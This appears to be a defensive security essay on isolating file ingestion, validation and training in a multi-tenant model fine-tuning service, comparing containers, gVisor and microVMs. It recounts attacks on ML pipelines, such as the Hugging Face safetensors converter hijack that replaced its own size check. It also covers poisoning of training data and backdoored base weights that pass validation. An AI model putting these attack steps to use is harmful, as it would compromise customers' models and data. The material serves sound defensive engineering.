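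In March 2026, Unit 42 reported a similar problem with the permissions of AI agents on Google's Vertex AI, and Google revised its documentation. In June, *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) detailed the upload attack in which a stranger registers a victim's predictable storage name. The attacker could automatically swap the uploaded model in about 1.4 seconds, before Google's system read it at about 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker could use the stolen access token to read other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, list the names of the victim's BigQuery tables, and read internal logs.

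Google finished fixing the flaw on 15 April. The fix is in the Python library that customers install, so an old notebook can remain vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) found no CVE for the flaw from either Unit 42 or Google.

### What the CVE lists mean for each design

A service that accepts customers' code can mostly ignore the hundreds of kernel CVEs when it assesses the risk from hostile customers. At best, a kernel flaw lets a customer run native code in a process the customer already controls, which Python's standard library already allows. SAP's customers would have gained nothing from TensorFlow's 432 CVEs. The operator's safety depends on the sandbox, the internal network and the cloud permissions, and many problems in those never get a CVE.

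A customer who trains on scraped data in an otherwise sound container could lose that data to a hostile file if the framework is unpatched. The operator should therefore keep its ready-made containers up to date to protect customers, but should not rely on those updates to isolate customers from one another.

A data-only service depends on its parsers and validators for security. Bedrock, for example, automatically checks an uploaded file and converts it to a standard chat format, according to BestHub's *Boost Model Accuracy by 66% with Amazon Bedrock Reinforcement Fine‑Tuning*. An attacker's bytes first reach the program that does this. Few kernel CVEs apply after that, because customers' examples don't choose operations or set the operations' attributes.

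| Problem | Data-only service | Service that exposes single steps | Code-accepting service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel flaw triggered by an odd attribute | Out of reach | Out of reach, unless customers can set the attribute | Gives the customer nothing new |
| Kernel flaw triggered by values or shapes | Reachable in a few programs | Easier to reach, since tensors arrive directly | Gives the customer nothing new |
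| Flaw in a decoder or file parser | The most likely way in | Matters if the service decodes images | Matters only on shared machines that open uploads |
| Flaw in a checkpoint loader | Out of reach | Matters if customers can upload adapters | Matters only on shared machines that load models |
| Flaw in the container toolkit or GPU driver | Useful after another flaw has given the attacker code | Useful after another flaw has given the attacker code | A direct route to other tenants |
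| Overly broad cloud permissions | Useful after another flaw has given the attacker code | Useful after another flaw has given the attacker code | A direct route to other tenants, usually with no CVE |

Prioritizing by CVE count would therefore misdirect a company's effort under either design. A service that accepts only data should patch Pillow, FFmpeg and its dataset library before pooling kernels, while a service that accepts code should patch the container toolkit and review what its job accounts can read.

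### When a kernel flaw still matters

Kernel flaws become more serious when one process serves several tenants. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes a pool of machines that trains several LoRA models in lock-step, "often from different users", which keeps the GPUs busy even when each customer sends small batches. ModelScope's *Multi-Tenancy Training* (2026) describes an open-source system that lets customers with different adapter ranks train on one shared base model. It promises complete isolation, meaning separate adapters, optimizers and loss functions. These keep customers' results apart, but they would not stop a faulty kernel from reading another customer's data if both customers' tensors were in the same process.

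A token number too large for the embedding table would crash only the sender's job if that job ran in its own process. In a process shared with other customers on an Nvidia GPU, the failed assertion would stop all later GPU work, including their training. If the kernel read memory outside the table instead of crashing, the sender would get back log-probabilities that depended on that memory, which reveal far more than the training loss that a data-only service reports. No public evidence suggests that Tinker fails to check token numbers first.

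Sharing a pool can also let one customer corrupt another's training through an ordinary calculation. Trainers often shrink large gradients by dividing them by their overall norm. If a service calculated one norm across all the adapters in a pool, a customer who sent a loss weight of NaN would turn every customer's gradients into NaN, without any memory error. Calculating the norm separately for each adapter avoids this.

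A kernel flaw could also help a customer escape a restricted grader, but only if the programming language enforces the restriction. OpenAI's Python grader can import 16 packages, including NumPy and scikit-learn but not PyTorch or TensorFlow. Corrupting NumPy's memory would gain the customer little, because the grader can already run any Python code. To escape, the customer would need a flaw in whatever blocks the network and limits the disk.

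If a service instead let customers write graders or losses in a small language of tensor operations, with no Python and no files, and ran them inside the training process, customers would choose each operation, its attributes and its inputs. Fuzzing scripts like *IvySyn*'s would become usable attacks, and the minority of *IvySyn*'s crashes that might give an attacker control over memory would need urgent attention. TensorFlow's long list of kernel CVEs is a fair measure of risk only for this design. Tinker avoids it by keeping the custom function on the customer's computer.

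Numeric settings that determine tensor shapes can also reach kernels. An adapter rank of 0 would create empty tensors, a common trigger for kernel crashes. Batch size also affects tensor shapes. In Tinker, a customer can also request the log-probabilities of several candidate tokens at each position, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice question. For a text of 32,000 tokens, four candidates require 128,000 numbers. If a service accepted 100,000 candidates, it would need 3.2 billion numbers, which take up 12.8 GB at four bytes each.

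The service has to limit the total memory that the combined settings need, as well as the range of each setting, because several values that are reasonable alone can be too large together.

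## Where should the trust boundary sit?

The fine-tuning company could put its trust boundary inside the framework, around the whole training job, or between the machines that open outside files and the machines that train. Each protects different things, and the company can combine them.

### Hardening the frameworks

The best reason to make PyTorch and TensorFlow safe for untrusted models is that most people will never build a sandbox. A student who loads a stranger's checkpoint on a laptop depends on the loader's defaults. When PyTorch made weights-only loading the default in version 2.6, everyone who upgraded got the protection without reading a security policy. Better design can also remove a whole kind of attack, as it did with Safetensors.

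Complete models are much harder to protect. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes PickleBall, a research tool that reads the source code of the library behind a model, works out which operations the model's pickle file needs, and blocks the rest. This is more careful than using one allow-list for every model, but PickleBall still rejects more than 20% of harmless models. Sharing only the weights avoids this problem, though users still have to trust whoever supplies the model's code.

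A hardened loader still runs in the same process as the customer's data and the job's credentials, so one missed flaw exposes both. The company should install every improvement the frameworks offer, but it can't set the framework developers' priorities or predict which flaw somebody will find next.

### Sandboxing the whole job

A sandbox can contain attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it puts the same limits on hostile code whether that code comes from a decoder, a kernel, a configuration file or the model's own Python. TensorFlow's maintainers recommend a sandbox for untrusted models. It is also the only one of these approaches that lets customers bring their own code.

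The weakness is that the sandbox also contains valuable things, including the retailer's photographs, the base model and the weights the job is producing. Someone who takes over the job through a scraped image can alter the finished model without leaving the sandbox, and can copy the photographs if the job has any way to send data out. The sandbox protects the company's other customers but does little to protect the retailer.

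A training job also needs access that a strict sandbox would block, such as the GPU driver, fast links to other machines and shared storage. GPU access has repeatedly led to sandbox escapes. After Nvidia patched the 2024 flaw in its container toolkit, Wiz found a way around the patch, and Nvidia fixed both flaws in version 1.17.4.

### Opening the files elsewhere

Parsing a file takes seconds and rarely needs a GPU, a network connection or a password. The company can therefore do the risky parsing on ordinary servers, in tightly restricted sandboxes, and pass on only numbers in simple layouts. A small program can fully check the format of that output, but could not do this for a HEIC photograph or a pickle.

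Journalists already use a tool built this way, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's Dangerzone, which cleans suspicious documents before anyone reads them. Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) explain in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* that its designers assume a determined attacker will take over the program that opens the document. That program runs in a container without network access and sends out only pixels, which another container turns back into a PDF. Dangerzone's design document treats the pixels as untrusted because an attacker may control the program that sends them. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit*, the auditors still suggested hardening the desktop application, which handles files from the untrusted side.

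This design is less flexible, because the company cannot reduce an unusual model with its own Python code to a table of numbers. It also has to build and maintain a converter, which attackers can target. But nearly every input to a data-only service does reduce to numbers, so the main boundary of such a service belongs between ingestion and training. The company should still sandbox the training job, which is easier when the job reads only prepared files because it then needs access to little else.

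### From download to training job

When engineers approve a model, they record its commit and the hash of every file. A fetching program downloads each file, checks its hash without opening it, and rejects anything that doesn't match.

A retailer's upload has no earlier hash to match, so the fetcher computes one on arrival, and later machines use it to check that they have the same bytes. Requiring scraped images to match the dataset maintainer's hashes would discard many harmless images. The company could accept mismatches and still be safe from hostile files, because the next steps treat every image as hostile, but it would lose a defence against images swapped to poison the model.

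A parser then opens the file in a disposable sandbox, which the company creates for one source and destroys afterwards. The sandbox contains nothing of value except the parser and its input, and it has no credentials or network connection. The HDF5 trick from July 2026 would have exposed no secrets here. Because a separate program does the downloading, the sandbox also has no ordinary traffic to the hub that an intruder could use to disguise their own.

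The parser converts the file inside the same sandbox. It turns a checkpoint into a safetensors file, a photograph into raw pixels at one of a few permitted sizes, and captions into token IDs. It converts the publisher's configuration into a fixed set of fields, each holding a number or a choice from a list.

Tokenizing in the sandbox keeps the publisher's tokenizer file there too, so an attacker who used the SentencePiece flaw of January 2026 would have controlled only the sandbox. The company needs the same isolation when it serves the finished model, because it has to open the tokenizer again.

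A raw image of 768 by 768 pixels takes up 1,769,472 bytes, so a million of them take up about 1.8 terabytes. To save space, the company can have a separate program compress the pixels again after validation. The training job then decodes only files that the company wrote.

A validator, described below, checks the parser's output and writes what it accepts to storage that the training job can read but not change. It also records a hash of each accepted file. The training job checks files against these hashes and opens only those that match.

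### What the validator checks

The validator runs outside the parser's sandbox and shares no code with the parser, so a single flaw is unlikely to defeat both. It can be short because the layouts are fixed, and it should be written in a memory-safe language. Its input may come from a program an attacker controls, so it runs in its own sandbox, also without credentials.

| Converted input | Types | Shapes | Ranges | Sizes |
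|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The expected number format | Exactly the tensor names and shapes of a supported architecture | No NaN or infinity | File length matches the shapes |
| Images | One-byte whole numbers | Three colours, and a permitted height and width | Any value from 0 to 255 | Height × width × 3 bytes, with a limit on images per example |
| Text | Four-byte whole numbers | One row per example, neither empty nor too long | From 0 to one less than the vocabulary size | Four bytes per token |
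| Labels and boxes | Whole numbers, or ordinary decimals | One label per object, four coordinates per box | Known classes, and boxes inside the image | Limit on objects per image |
| Configuration | A number or a listed choice | Fixed fields, with no nesting | Limits for each field | Limit on the memory that all the settings need together |

These checks block several of the kernel flaws that data could reach. Triggering TensorFlow's DrawBoundingBoxesV2 flaw required boxes without four coordinates, triggering its EditDistance flaw required a negative position, and an embedding table lookup goes wrong only if a token number is too large. The validator would reject all three inputs before the kernel ran, even if the framework were years out of date.

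The text check should also reject control tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the model's turn in a conversation. A caption can contain the written form of such a token, and some tokenizers convert it into the real one. The company's own code can add legitimate control tokens after validation.

Safetensors files need more checking than the format's reputation suggests. Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reports that the library did not check for exceptional values such as NaN, which can ruin a model. The report also warns that two programs might interpret the text header differently because its rules were too imprecise. A validator could then approve one set of tensors while the training job loaded another. An appendix discusses polyglots, files that are valid in two formats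 at once.

The validator can fix both problems by writing a new file instead of approving the one it received. It copies the numbers it has checked, generates the header itself, and leaves out anything it could not parse.

### When someone attacks the converter

Hugging Face once ran a public service that converted PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. A user entered the name of any public repository, including somebody else's, and a bot called SFconvertbot proposed the converted file to the owner. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how to hijack the service with a malicious checkpoint. The converter opened checkpoints with PyTorch's loader without restrictions, so a malicious one could run code inside the service. Trail of Bits had reported the same weakness in safetensors' conversion tool about eleven months earlier.

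The converter refused to finish if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, and the researchers' first test file failed this check because their added code made it larger. They then had the checkpoint replace the size-checking function in the running program with one that always passed. The check could not stop the attack because it ran in the process that the attacker controlled.

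The bot's access token was stored in an environment variable in the same sandbox, which could contact outside servers. HiddenLayer confirmed the outside connection but did not take the token. An attacker with the token could have proposed changes to any repository on the hub under the name of an official bot, whose proposals owners tended to accept. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them.

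HiddenLayer's researchers also built a small copy of the setup and found that a change to the running program persisted after the page was reloaded. An attacker could have replaced the function that saves converted models, and the service would have altered every model that later users submitted. HiddenLayer published its findings on 21 February 2024, after contacting Hugging Face, and had no evidence that anyone had done this.

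The fine-tuning company's design avoids each of these mistakes, but a validator still cannot detect wrong values in a well-formed file. A hijacked converter could change a model's weights but keep all their names and shapes, and the file would pass validation.

If a sandbox handles only one publisher's checkpoint, the publisher gains nothing by taking it over, because they already chose the weights. The danger comes from mixing sources. Suppose one sandbox decodes 1,000 pictures scraped from hundreds of websites, and an attacker uses one of them to take over the decoder. The attacker could then replace the other 999 with pictures that pass every check. In Carlini and colleagues' LAION-400M experiment, swapping about that many images was enough to poison the model.

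The company should therefore give each website its own sandbox, or at least keep the batches small. It can also reconvert a sample of files in a fresh sandbox with a different decoder and compare the results. JPEG decoders round slightly differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small pixel differences.

A converter that works correctly can still carry an attack across the boundary if it copies metadata. In the FlexTok flaw, the malicious settings were in the metadata of a safetensors header, so a converter that kept the metadata would pass the attack on. Photographs can hold free-text fields about the camera and location, Parquet files hold metadata about their columns, and the sender chooses every file name. The company should drop all of this and number the files itself. If a field matters, such as the one that records that a phone was held sideways, the parser can rotate the pixels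 and then discard the field.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The sandbox can be an ordinary container, a container under gVisor, or a microVM, which is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. They differ mainly in how much of the host's Linux kernel a hostile program can reach. An ordinary container shares that kernel. gVisor, which is written in the memory-safe language Go, imitates the kernel and handles most of the program's requests itself. A microVM has its own kernel.

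*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run AI-written code. The table combines its count of published flaws over 24 months with start-up times from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) and the limits in Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a service that offers both stronger options.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured start-up time | 0.57 seconds (Docker) | 0.68 seconds | 1.9 seconds (Kata Containers), 2.4 seconds (Firecracker) |
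| Start-up time on Google Cloud | Not given | Under 0.2 seconds | One to two seconds |
| Extra resources on Google Cloud | Not given | Low, and varies with use | A quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory each |
| CVEs, May 2024 to May 2026 | 4 in runc, all escapes | 3, no escapes | 2 in Firecracker and 2 in Cloud Hypervisor, 3 of them escapes or potential escapes |
| GPUs on Google Cloud | Yes | Some models | No |

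The two sets of start-up times are closer than they look. Docker accounts for most of gVisor's 0.68 seconds, so gVisor itself added about a tenth of a second. *Goldilocks Isolation* is about Edera, a competing product, but its microVM figures are near the top of Google's range or slightly above it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found roughly 3,500 CVEs for the Linux kernel, far more than for the sandboxes in the same period. A kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger threatens anyone relying on a container, whereas an attacker inside a microVM who exploits one has usually compromised only the guest's kernel. Small counts are weak evidence about which sandbox is safest, though. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left the microVM engine libkrun out of their ranking because it had no CVEs, which may only mean that few people have looked for flaws in it.

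Upkeep and configuration may matter as much as the type of sandbox. One of the microVM products had not changed its default version of Firecracker for 399 days, so the default predated the disclosure of both of Firecracker's 2026 flaws. The container product ran its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's normal system call filter. A company that buys a sandbox should check for outdated defaults and privileged containers before comparing architectures.

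Decoding should run well in gVisor because most of the work is computation. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for processor work or memory access, but large slowdowns for programs that make many small system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about a healthcare deployment of AI agents, found sequential file reads to be 20 to 40% slower under gVisor. That should matter little for a JPEG decoder, which spends far more time calculating than reading.

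Disposable sandboxes are practical at very large scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek's models practise using tools during training. One unit of about 160 machines starts around 3 million sandboxes a day, or nearly 19,000 per machine. Each machine can hold up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers at once. Those densities depend on sandboxes being idle while they wait for the model's next action, so a machine that decodes images continuously would hold far fewer.

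DeepSeek's layout resembles the one proposed here. Its GPU servers are trusted, its sandboxes are not, and the two may connect only through one gateway. The platform also has a faster mode for short tasks, which reuses containers and cleans them up as well as it can between tasks. File conversion should not use that mode, because leftover changes made the Hugging Face converter so dangerous.

MicroVMs are therefore the best choice for conversion, even at the slowest measured speed. Suppose the company scrapes 10 million images from 200,000 websites and starts one microVM per site. At 2.4 seconds each, start-up takes 40 minutes in total with 200 running at a time. By Google's figures, those 200 would use 50 processor cores and about 25 GiB of memory beyond what the decoders need. The retailer's own upload needs only one microVM, so start-up adds under three seconds to a job that may last hours.

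### GPUs and the sandbox around the training job

The GPU limits mainly affect the sandbox around the training job, since conversion can run on ordinary processors. According to Google Cloud, gVisor works with several Nvidia data-centre GPUs, but only for programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It does not generally support RDMA, which lets machines read each other's memory directly and which large multi-machine jobs often rely on. It protects the Linux kernel but leaves some flaws in Nvidia's driver exposed.

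Google supports only certain driver versions, which avoids much of the updating that led the engineer Landon Clipp to reject gVisor for GPUs. A company renting other people's machines may not be able to limit driver versions this way. Google's microVMs (small virtual machines) cannot use GPUs, but Clipp's platform shows that microVMs can if someone does the engineering.

Speed is a smaller obstacle. Most traffic between a program and its GPU passes through shared memory, where gVisor (2023) reports no overhead. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training in a virtual machine with direct access to between one and eight GPUs was 13% slower on average than on the bare server. That would add roughly $1,300 to a $10,000 job. The slowdown was greater for recent models on faster GPUs, which a fine-tuning company is likely to use.

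Small jobs could share a GPU, but some ways of sharing isolate them better than others. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) explains that time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the whole GPU, does not guarantee isolation, and Google advises against it for sandboxed jobs. Some data-centre GPUs can instead be split in hardware into partitions of a few fixed sizes, which gives much stronger separation. A retailer's adapter might fit in one partition, which would be cheaper than leaving the rest of the GPU idle.

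### The retailer's job, input by input

The table applies the design to each input in the retailer's job.

| Input | What the company does | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | Fetches a pinned commit, converts any pickle in a sandbox and checks every tensor | Code in a pickle, or a stranger's model under a reused name |
| Python files in the repository | Deletes them and uses its own model code | Code that runs despite the consent switch |
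| `config.json` | Copies the values it needs into its own form | A field that names a function or another repository |
| Tokenizer files | Opens them only in a sandbox | A memory flaw in the tokenizer's parser |
| Chat template | Writes its own | Commands in a template, or hidden changes to training conversations |
| Scraped images | Decodes them in one microVM per website | Decoder flaws, and one site altering another site's pictures |
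| Scraped captions | Tokenizes them in a sandbox with a time limit | Text that stalls the tokenizer, or imitates control tokens |
| Ready-made public dataset | Accepts only a few formats and ignores scripts and settings | Loading scripts, references to local files and templates |
| Retailer's photographs and table | Parses them in one sandbox and matches names only to uploaded files | A hostile GIF or HEIC file, or a name that points to the company's files |
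| Retailer's settings | Reads each one as a number and limits their combined memory use | A changed optimizer target, or a job that exhausts the GPU |
| Saved checkpoints | Stores them where only that job can write and checks their hashes | A replacement planted by a cluster peer |
| Traffic between GPUs | Gives each job its own network | Commands from another tenant |

Isolated ingestion doesn't help with the last row and helps little with the one above it. A peer who can connect to a PyTorch port doesn't need to send a file through the converter, so the company needs the network separation however it handles parsing.

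The steps back each other up. Suppose one of the retailer's photographs is a HEIC file that takes over libheif. The attacker now controls a microVM that contains the retailer's own upload, has no network connection and will soon be destroyed. They can send the validator false pixels, but only in place of the retailer's own pictures. To go further, they need a flaw in the microVM or in the validator, which reads only fixed-size arrays. Before the company isolated ingestion, the same file would have given them control of a data-loading worker with access to the shared storage and the upload token.

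A company that can't build all of this at once should start by removing credentials and network access from the machines that open files. That requires no new format or validator, and it would have prevented the worst consequences of both the Hugging Face intrusion and the converter attack.

### What gets through any boundary

Poisoned captions and photographs pass every check because they are valid data. The company can limit how many examples it takes from each source. A fixed maximum makes more sense than a percentage, since poisoning depends more on the number of bad examples than on their share. This limit won't stop an attacker who controls many websites or accounts.

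Backdoored weights pass validation for the same reason. The validator can confirm that a base model has the right tensors in the right shapes, but it can't detect how the model will behave when a particular phrase appears. Testing the model's behaviour helps only if the testers use the trigger. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found in experiments with Pythia, but the company can't count on that, because it doesn't know whether there is a backdoor to remove. Its main protection is its choice of publisher, along with a pinned hash to confirm that it received the publisher's real file.

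Code that customers need to run can't be converted into anything simpler. If the retailer wants its own training loop on the company's GPUs, or a model whose design exists only in its Python files, the company has to sandbox the whole job and accept the GPU limits above. It should give the job its own virtual machine, its own network, and credentials that can read only the retailer's files and expire when the job ends. The converter still protects the retailer's code from hostile images in the scraped collection.
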